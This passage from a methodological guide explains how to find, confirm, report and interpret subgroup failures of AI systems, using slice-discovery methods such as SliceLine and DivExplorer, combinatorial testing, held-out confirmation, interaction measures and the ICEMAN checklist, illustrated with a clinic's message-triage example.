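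Slice Finder does not report narrower slices within a slice that already qualifies, so raising the effect-size threshold can uncover problems it would otherwise miss. In the clinic, the effect size is 0.17 for all voice messages and 0.27 for second-language voice messages. With a threshold of 0.15, the search reports all voice messages as one slice and stops there. With a threshold of 0.2, that slice no longer qualifies, and the search reports second-language voice messages, the 9% cell.

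Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, criticise this rule because it can hide the slices with the largest errors. Their method gives every slice a score:

score = α × (slice error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (total cases / slice cases − 1).

The first part raises the score of slices with a high error rate, and the second lowers the score of small slices. The user sets α, the weight on errors. The published algorithm lists 0.5 as its default, but at that value no slice can have a positive score, because the slice would have to contain more errors than the whole dataset. At 0.95, the clinic's highest-scoring slice is all voice messages, and the 9% cell ranks first only if α is above about 0.97.

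SliceLine can avoid checking every combination because adding a trait to a description never adds cases or errors. If only 90 messages concern a certain topic and the minimum slice size is 100, the search can skip every narrower slice within that topic. Similar limits on how many errors a slice can contain let it discard other slices without missing the highest-scoring ones.

DivExplorer, which Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis present in *Looking for Trouble*, calculates the difference between a slice's failure rate and the overall rate for every slice above a minimum size. It does not penalise small slices, so those it ranks highest tend to be close to that minimum, where chance has the most effect. The paper also proves that dividing a trait such as age more finely never hides a difference, because at least one of the narrower bands must be at least as far from the average as the original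 band. This follows from arithmetic alone, so it also applies to differences caused by chance.

Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), in *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*, applied the method to COMPAS, software for predicting reoffending. Among men under 25 with more than three prior offences, the false positive rate was 68%, compared with 9% overall. They set a minimum of about 100 defendants per slice, but a false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend. The published test statistic implies that this slice contained only 20 to 25 such people. An evaluator should apply the minimum size to the cases used to calculate the rate.

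DivExplorer also divides each slice's difference from the overall rate among its traits using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. The clinic's 9% cell is 6.2 points above the overall rate. The method attributes 2.4 of those points to second-language writing and 3.8 to voice. These figures cannot show whether the traits interact, because the method divides the effect of any interaction among the traits involved.

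The table applies each score to the eight subgroups defined by the clinic's two traits.

| Search | Score or order | First choice for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and colleagues; maximum subgroup discrepancy | Gap from the overall rate, weighted by size | First-language typed, or all second-language if only worse-than-average groups count |
| Slice Finder | Fewest traits, then largest size, above a standardised effect | All voice at a threshold of 0.15; second-language voice at 0.2 |
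| SliceLine | Ratio to the overall rate, with a penalty for small size | All voice at α = 0.95; second-language voice above about 0.97 |
| DivExplorer | Difference from the overall rate, above a minimum size | Second-language voice, if the minimum is 2% or less |

Only SliceLine uses ratios, but how each method treats slice size matters more. Every slice is compared with the same overall rate, so dividing by that rate or subtracting it ranks the slices in the same order. None of the scores measures interaction, so the choice between additive and multiplicative interaction does not arise. DivExplorer's ranking is the most useful for an evaluator worried about small, badly served groups, provided that a second stage removes findings due to chance.

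### Covering every combination of input settings

A search of existing data cannot find failures in combinations that the data do not contain. Software engineers have a method for writing tests that fill such gaps, called *t*-way combinatorial testing. It chooses a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any *t* settings. With *t* = 2, four messages are enough for three two-valued settings:

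| Test | Language | Input | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Typed | Short |
| 2 | First | Voice | Long |
| 3 | Second | Typed | Long |
| 4 | Second | Voice | Short |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of values. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of settings. For ten two-valued settings, six tests can cover all 180 pairs of values, and 12 can cover all 960 combinations of three. Testing every full combination would take 1,024 tests. However, covering every pair does not guarantee covering larger combinations. For example, the four tests above include no long second-language voice message.

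The method suits ordinary software because a bug that depends on two settings usually appears every time they coincide. An AI system may fail only sometimes. If it misses 9% of second-language voice messages, a single test has a 91% chance of finding nothing wrong. The evaluator needs 32 different messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. Even then, the evaluator would learn little about the rate, because a cell with a 2% miss rate would also produce at least one miss in 48% of such samples.

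Covering a combination therefore means only that the evaluator has tried it. Estimating its failure rate takes many cases, such as the 160 per cell that the clinic needs to detect a 7-point gap. An evaluator can sensibly use *t*-way testing to choose which combinations to include, then write enough distinct messages for each. *t*-way testing can also expose gaps in an existing test set. Sagadeeva and Boehm describe related database research on finding the broadest combinations with too few cases. An evaluator could list these combinations before searching for failures.

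### Results from face analysis and language models

Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, trained two standard image models to classify gender from faces and tested them on three datasets. Their audit formed groups by combining demographic attributes, such as race and age, with image features, such as lighting, image quality and accessories. The table shows the accuracy of one model, ResNet-50.

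| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Worst group's accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 92.34% | 65.91% | 26.43 points |
| FairFace | 92.78% | 71.74% | 21.04 points |
| CelebA | 98.94% | 91.43% | 7.51 points |

On UTKFace, accuracy was still 86.59% for brightly lit images, the worst-performing group defined by a single image feature. The paper does not report accuracy for demographic groups alone, so readers cannot calculate how much of the remaining drop is due to interaction.

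Aslam and colleagues excluded very small groups but do not state the minimum size or give confidence intervals. The percentages suggest that the worst groups in UTKFace and FairFace had roughly 30 to 50 images. For example, 65.91% matches 29 correct answers out of 44. If that count is right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 51% to 78%, without correcting for the group having been picked as the worst of many. Because of that selection, the true accuracy is probably higher than 65.91%. But chance alone is very unlikely to explain the low score, because if the model were as accurate on this group as it is overall, it would make 15 or more errors on 44 images in fewer than one in a million samples.

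The same problem affects Aslam and colleagues' test of remedies. Retraining with more weight on rare groups raised the worst group's accuracy on UTKFace to 74.19%, which is consistent with 23 correct out of 31. The group sizes suggest this was a different group from the original worst one. Another method, Group DRO, cut the gap from 26.43 to 16.68 points, but nearly 3 points of that reduction came from lower overall accuracy. They trained each version only once, so some of the differences between remedies may be due to chance.

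Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, studied how well such patterns hold up in language models. Their procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. It divides the questions into a discovery set and a held-out set, and compares each property's error gap in the discovery set with gaps from randomly shuffled copies. A property that stands out must then show a gap of at least 10 points in the same direction in the held-out set.

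The first test of JANUS used 160 questions about linked tables, answered by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The model failed 65% of the questions that needed a longer chain of lookups and 7.5% of the rest. JANUS confirmed this pattern, although the gap fell from 67 points in the discovery set to 48 in the held-out set. It also confirmed that the error rate was higher, at 72.5%, when a long-chain question was also indirect, naming a staff badge instead of a project. The published rates imply that long-chain questions without the indirect wording still had a 57.5% error rate, so the long chain accounts for most of the increase.

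Results differed on 115 questions from LongBench v2, a public test of reading long documents. The model got about half of them wrong, and SliceLine found combinations with error rates of 85–93%. JANUS confirmed none of the 41 individual properties on its list. In a separate analysis, questions with many named entities and similar phrases had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than other questions in the discovery set, but only 5 points lower in the held-out set.

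SliceLine's findings may still be true, because JANUS did not retest those combinations. JANUS also had little power with so few questions. It would confirm a true 15-point difference less than 4% of the time, and the difference would have to be about 46 points for an 80% chance of confirmation. The shuffled copies offered no advantage over standard methods. When Repantis and colleagues simulated LongBench audits with no real patterns, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of them, compared with 1.4% when they used the Benjamini–Hochberg method for the discovery stage.

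Other recent methods search for features that nobody has labelled. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose failure patterns for vision models, then a second model to find matching image regions. *CB-SLICE* (2026) traces a vision model's errors to intermediate concepts that the model predicts. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) uses an annotator's judgments about which errors in detecting toxic comments belong together. Its best methods reached competitive accuracy on several slices using 2–10% of the available labels. Such methods widen the search, which makes it more important to check the results on new data.

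### Confirming a find on fresh data

Sagadeeva and Boehm are too optimistic when they argue that false discoveries are unlikely because SliceLine reports only a few top slices, sets a minimum size and leaves a person to inspect the results. Reporting only the top slices inflates their observed failure rates, because they are picked as the most extreme of many, and a person can usually think of a reason for a chance pattern.

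The evaluator should instead separate the search from the test:

1. Divide the data at random, keeping all prompts from one template, or all messages from one patient, in the same part.
2. Search one part freely, using any score, depth or cut-point.
3. Write down a few candidates, with exact definitions, the measure and its tolerance.
4. Test only those candidates on the other part or on newly collected cases.

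The correction for multiple tests in the last step then covers only the few candidates, however many combinations the search examined. *humancompatible.detect* (2025), a Python toolkit, has separate functions for finding the most affected subgroup and for checking a named one against a tolerance. Using both on the same data would make this correction too small, because it would not account for the other combinations searched.

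Suppose the clinic's evaluator searches 400 non-overlapping combinations, each with 40 urgent messages. The system's true miss rate is 5% in 380 of them and 15% in the other 20. The search returns a combination with 10 misses in 40, or 25%. No combination has a true rate that high, but there is about a 75% chance that at least one reaches 25% in the sample.

The evaluator then collects 200 new messages with the same combination of features, and the system misses 30 of them, or 15%. The rate fell because twenty combinations were equally bad, and the search ranked this one first because its 40 messages happened to include more misses than expected. The new messages played no part in the selection, so their miss rate is not biased upwards. The new 95% interval, from 10.7% to 20.6%, lies entirely above the clinic's 8% limit, so the finding is still useful.

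With smaller groups, more of the finds would be entirely false. If each combination had only 20 messages, five misses would give it a miss rate of 25%. About 22% of the combinations at or above that rate would be ordinary ones, and their miss rate would fall to around 5% on fresh data.

Newly collected cases are often better than held-out data for confirming candidate combinations, because the evaluator now knows which rare combinations to collect. Suppose the evaluator tests five candidates, with a Bonferroni correction, against a known failure rate of 5%. If a candidate's true failure rate is 15%, the chance of confirming that it exceeds 5% is only 39% with 40 held-out messages for that candidate, but about 99% with 200 new ones. A candidate that isn't confirmed on a small held-out sample may still have a higher failure rate.

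The test works only once on the same data. If the evaluator looks at the held-out results, changes the definition of a candidate and tests it again, the held-out cases have become part of the search. Training a model to pass a search has a similar effect. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, classifiers that met a limit for every combination in the training data slightly exceeded it on new data, though mostly by less than half of the limit.

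A claim of interaction requires fresh cases in all four cells, not only in the combination the search found. The luck that raised that combination's miss rate also raised the estimated interaction, because the formula adds that rate.

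## Reporting and interpreting a subgroup finding

Suppose the clinic's evaluator collects 2,000 new urgent messages for each of the four cells, and the system misses 40, 80, 100 and 180 of them, so the miss rates are again 2%, 4%, 5% and 9%. If the evaluator reported only that second-language voice messages "fail significantly more often", readers could not tell how often the system misses them, which group they were compared with, or whether the two traits interact.

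### One table for all four cells

Knol and VanderWeele (2012), in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, ask researchers to report four things:

1. the result in every cell, compared with a single reference group, preferably with counts and absolute rates
2. the effect of each trait within each level of the other
3. the interaction on both the additive and the multiplicative scale, with confidence intervals and p-values
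4. the variables that the analysis adjusted for.

*Effect modification and interaction*, a guide from the European drug safety research network ENCePP, still refers researchers to this format. For the clinic, the first two parts fit in one table, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Typed | Voice | Effect of voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-language | 40 of 2,000: 2.0% (1.5–2.7%), reference group | 100 of 2,000: 5.0% (4.1–6.0%) | +3.0 points (1.9 to 4.1) |
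| Second-language | 80 of 2,000: 4.0% (3.2–5.0%) | 180 of 2,000: 9.0% (7.8–10.3%) | +5.0 points (3.5 to 6.5) |
| Effect of second language | +2.0 points (0.9 to 3.1) | +4.0 points (2.4 to 5.6) | |

The next table gives the gap and both interactions. Its last column has the wider intervals that a Bonferroni correction requires for ten tests.

| Measure | Estimate (95% interval) | p-value | Interval if this is one of ten tests |
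|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the 9% cell and the reference group | 7.0 points (5.6 to 8.4) | Below 0.0001 | 5.0 to 9.0 |
| Additive interaction | 0.020 (0.001 to 0.039) | 0.039 | −0.007 to 0.047 |
| Rate-ratio interaction | 0.90 (0.58 to 1.40) | 0.64 | 0.48 to 1.70 |

Each interaction's standard error is √(*V*/*n*), where *V* is defined as in the earlier sample-size formula. For the additive interaction, the standard error is 0.0097. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the ratio, the evaluator calculates the interval for the logarithm and then exponentiates the endpoints. Both intervals assume that the messages are independent.

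A researcher who has only ratios can report the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI), but its sampling distribution is skewed. *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that when Bayesian intervals for such measures missed the true value, the misses were split more evenly between too high and too low than with the usual symmetric intervals.

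The fourth part is short here because the evaluator did not adjust for anything. An AI audit should also state the system version, the number of planned tests, who labelled the messages as urgent and which messages the evaluator excluded. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) argues that documenting such choices helps others interpret the results, since some of the choices affect what an evaluation finds.

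Knol and VanderWeele suggest using the cell with the lowest risk as the reference group. The evaluator should choose that cell in the plan, because choosing the cell with the lowest measured rate after seeing the results tends to exaggerate every gap.

### Why one reference group matters

Researchers often give each subgroup its own reference group. For the clinic, this would mean comparing voice messages with typed ones within each language group.

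| Miss rate relative to the reference group | Separate reference groups | One reference group |
|---|---|---|
| First-language, typed | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| First-language, voice | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second-language, typed | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Second-language, voice | 2.25 | 4.5 |

With separate reference groups, first-language voice messages seem to fare worst, and the two typed cells look equal. Readers cannot work out the true order because the ratio between the two reference groups is missing.

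Few published studies have given readers enough to work out the separate and joint effects of the factors they examined. *When One Depends on the Other* (Knol, Egger and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 225 observational studies from 20 leading journals, of which 138 examined interaction. Only 15 of those 138 (11%) reported the separate and joint effects, or enough of the regression results to calculate them. Another 58 reported effects within subgroups and a suitable test, 40 reported subgroup effects without properly comparing them, and 25 reported little more than a statement about significance. The share reporting separate and joint effects, or enough to calculate them, was hardly higher in epidemiology journals (12%) than in the others.

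The closest recent review covers randomised trials, so it does not show whether observational studies have improved. In *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes*, Shiroshita, Yamamoto and colleagues (2022) examined 52 trials published in ten leading medical journals in 2021. At least 45 reported differences between subgroups only on relative scales, and 11 corrected for multiple tests. They also criticise nearly all the trials that used logistic or similar models, because those trials treated the product term as a measure of interaction. This criticism seems too harsh, because the term does measure interaction on the model's scale.

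### What the clinic can conclude

The gap is well established. Its whole interval lies above the clinic's 3-point limit, even after correction for ten tests.

The miss rate is less clear. The interval for second-language voice messages starts at 7.8%, just below the clinic's limit of 8%, so the evaluator cannot say with 95% confidence that the system exceeds the limit. But a developer who has to prove that the system is safe for these patients has clearly not done so.

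If the additive interaction was the only one the evaluator planned to test, its interval of 0.1 to 3.9 points is some evidence that the combination is worse than the sum of the separate effects. The data do not show that the interaction exceeds the clinic's 1-point limit, because the interval includes values below 1. The ratio interval is too wide to show whether the true miss rate is higher or lower than multiplying the separate effects predicts, since it runs from 42% below that prediction to 40% above it.

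If the additive interaction was one of ten planned tests, the evidence for it is weak. With ten independent tests and no real interactions, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.039 or lower is about 33%. The result is not significant after a Bonferroni correction, and it would be significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg method only if at least eight of the ten p-values were 0.05 or lower. The evaluator should report it as a possible interaction to test again.

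### Does the combination cause the failures?

The finding that the system misses more second-language voice messages is descriptive, and it is enough for the clinic to decide that a nurse should check those messages. The table of rates cannot establish that the combination of second language and voice causes the misses, because that is a claim about what would happen if someone changed those traits.

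Epidemiologists distinguish two causal claims, effect modification and interaction. VanderWeele, in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, defines effect modification as a difference between groups in the effect of one intervention, and interaction in terms of the effects of two interventions. Knol and VanderWeele illustrate the difference with a programme that houses homeless adults who have chronic illnesses. Suppose it reduces hospital stays more among people with jobs, but only because employment is a proxy for better mental health. The programme could do more good by choosing people with jobs, but giving jobs to the others might not make it work better for them.

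Language could be a proxy in the same way. Suppose second-language speakers at the clinic tend to own older phones with poor microphones, and the microphones cause the extra transcription errors. Asking patients to type would still help second-language speakers more than first-language speakers, but training the transcription software on accented speech would not.

To claim effect modification, the evaluator has to adjust for other differences between people who dictate and people who type. Claiming causal interaction also requires adjusting for other differences between first-language and second-language speakers. Researchers do not always make clear which claim they intend. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology* examined 107 studies of whether pollution affects racial and ethnic groups differently, and in 23 of them the researchers described their approach only with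 terms such as "interaction" or "stratification".

### Unequal difficulty and wrong labels

Differences in message difficulty can produce all four of the clinic's rates and the interaction. Suppose the system misses 1% of urgent messages with clear symptoms and 21% of those with vague symptoms, regardless of language or input method.

| Urgent messages | Share with vague symptoms | Miss rate | Miss rate if 20% were vague |
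|---|---|---|---|
| First-language, typed | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Second-language, typed | 15% | 4% | 5% |
| First-language, voice | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Second-language, voice | 40% | 9% | 5% |

The last column shows the rates after reweighting each cell to the same mix of clear and vague messages, and every difference disappears. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting this kind of weighted comparison alongside the ordinary rates. It shows that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups whose cases differ.

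Reweighting can also hide a harm. If writing in a second language makes patients describe their symptoms less clearly, then language causes some of the misses by making messages vaguer, and adjusting for vagueness would remove part of the effect the evaluator wants to measure. Whatever the explanation, the system still misses 9% of these patients' urgent messages, so the description and the case for a nurse's review are unaffected.

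Wrong labels can also create an apparent interaction. Suppose the system's true miss rate for second-language voice messages is 7%, as addition predicts, but the person labelling the messages marked 43 of the 2,000 as urgent when they were routine. If the system correctly left all 43 in the routine queue, the evaluator would count them as misses. Adding them to the 137 real misses among the other 1,957 messages gives 180 misses, a measured rate of 9%.

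Errors on that scale are plausible. In the triage study by Gourabathina and colleagues, individual physicians agreed with the majority verdict of three physicians only 90.5% of the time on the original cases. The clinic could ask several nurses to label each message from an accurate transcript, without telling them the patient's language or how the message arrived.

Missing cases are harder to correct for. If the clinic learns that a message was urgent only when the patient calls again, it never counts the missed urgent messages from patients who give up. Pfohl and colleagues warn that subgroup rates and adjusted comparisons may both be invalid under such selection unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about how the selection works.

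### When changing a prompt shows a cause

Changing only one trait in a prompt gives the best evidence that the trait causes a failure, because the two versions cannot differ in difficulty or in who sent them. The evaluator also has to check that the correct answer stays the same. A patient's sex can change the right diagnosis, for example, so Gourabathina and colleagues removed cases containing gender-specific terms before swapping or deleting the patient's gender.

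Rewriting a patient's tone is riskier, since a language model asked to make a message more colourful may also change the symptoms. Gourabathina and colleagues had physicians judge the altered versions, with no physician seeing two versions of the same case. They then repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had not changed. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. The physicians' accuracy was stable partly because of how the cases were selected, so the models' falls are more informative. The researchers caution that an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation does not prove that two versions are medically equivalent.

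A test that changes words in a message supports a causal claim only about those words. Replacing "he" with "she" shows how a model responds to a stated gender, but not how it responds to other differences between messages written by men and women. Gourabathina and colleagues changed gender and tone separately, so their results cannot show whether the two interact.

### Judging whether a claim is credible

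Medical researchers have a checklist, ICEMAN, for judging claims that a treatment works better in some patients than in others. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) present it in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*. They started from 36 published criteria, had a panel select the most important, and revised the drafts after 17 potential users tried them. The version for single trials has five questions, each with four possible answers. The table adapts these questions to AI audits and applies them to the clinic's additive interaction, assuming that the evaluator ran ten tests without correction.

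| Question | Most credible | Least credible | The clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the evaluator predict the direction? | Correct prediction in an earlier plan | Explanation added afterwards, or wrong prediction | Credible if the plan predicted more misses than the sum |
| Does earlier evidence agree? | Clear result in a similar study | Earlier results point the other way | No earlier evidence |
| Could chance explain it? | Interaction p-value of 0.005 or less | Above 0.05 | 0.039, so chance is a likely explanation |
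| Were there few tests? | Three or fewer, or a correction for the number | More than ten, uncorrected | Ten, uncorrected |
| Did the evaluator avoid arbitrary cut-points? | Full range of values used | Cut-point chosen to maximise the difference | Does not apply to yes-or-no traits |

The manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, suggests a rating of moderate at best when two answers probably reduce credibility. Three do here, so "low" seems fairer. Even if the evaluator had tested nothing else, the p-value and the lack of earlier evidence would keep the rating at moderate or below. Replicating the result on new messages would help most.

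One of the manual's examples shows why the number of tests matters. In a trial of surgery on narrowed neck arteries, researchers tested more than 20 patient characteristics without correcting for the number of tests and found that the operation seemed riskier for patients on low-dose aspirin. A later trial randomly assigned patients to low or high doses, and the low-dose group did better.

Users of the manual are supposed to choose one effect measure before answering the questions, because the direction can depend on the scale, as it does for the clinic.

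ICEMAN generally excludes traits that the treatment can alter. In a trial of intensive insulin treatment, the treated group had more deaths than the control group among patients who spent less than three days in intensive care, and fewer among those who stayed longer. But the treatment shortened stays, so the short-stay patients in the two groups were no longer comparable. An AI evaluator would have the same problem when comparing short and long conversations with a chatbot whose confusing answers make conversations longer.

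Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are arbitrary. They also cannot say how well the ratings predict replication, because researchers rarely try to replicate subgroup findings. The questions are still useful, since an evaluator can answer most of them from the plan and the results.

### "No significant interaction" does not mean no interaction

The most common mistake is to treat a non-significant interaction as proof that no interaction exists. The clinic's ratio interaction has a p-value of 0.64, but its interval includes large interactions in both directions. Knol and VanderWeele avoid this mistake in an example about antidepressants, chronic illness and diabetes, where they describe a RERI of 0.36 (interval −0.003 to 0.73, p = 0.052) as a strong indication of a positive additive interaction.

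Ruling out a harmful interaction requires testing it against a tolerance, just as certifying a gap does, and the clinic's sample is too small for that test. Even if the miss rates had been 2%, 4%, 5% and 7%, which give an estimated interaction of zero, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the interaction would have been 1.5 points, above the 1-point tolerance. Lowering the bound to 1 point would take about 4,600 messages per cell.

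A related mistake is to infer an interaction because an effect is significant in one group and not in another. Knol and colleagues cite two surveys of clinical trials that found this error in 9 of 17 and 13 of 35 reports. Suppose the clinic had only 44 second-language voice messages and the system missed 4 of them, or 9%. First-language speakers would have a significant voice effect of 3 points, and second-language speakers would have a non-significant effect of 5 points. Someone who compared only the significance tests might conclude that voice transcription harms only first-language speakers.

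ICEMAN can lead evaluators to make the first mistake if they follow its advice as well as use its questions. Its creators designed it to assess claims that a difference exists, not claims that none does. Yet its scale labels a claim of very low credibility "very likely no effect modification" and recommends using the overall effect for every subgroup. *Effectiveness of dual active ingredient insecticide-treated nets in preventing malaria* applied that label to a comparison with a p-value of 0.88, but noted that the instrument cannot rule out a true difference.

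If the clinic followed the advice, it would apply the average voice effect of 4 points to both language groups. Using the average may be a reasonable default for a drug already shown to work overall. But when the clinic decides whether second-language voice messages need a nurse's review, it should use the miss rate for those messages and its interval, whether or not the interaction is significant.
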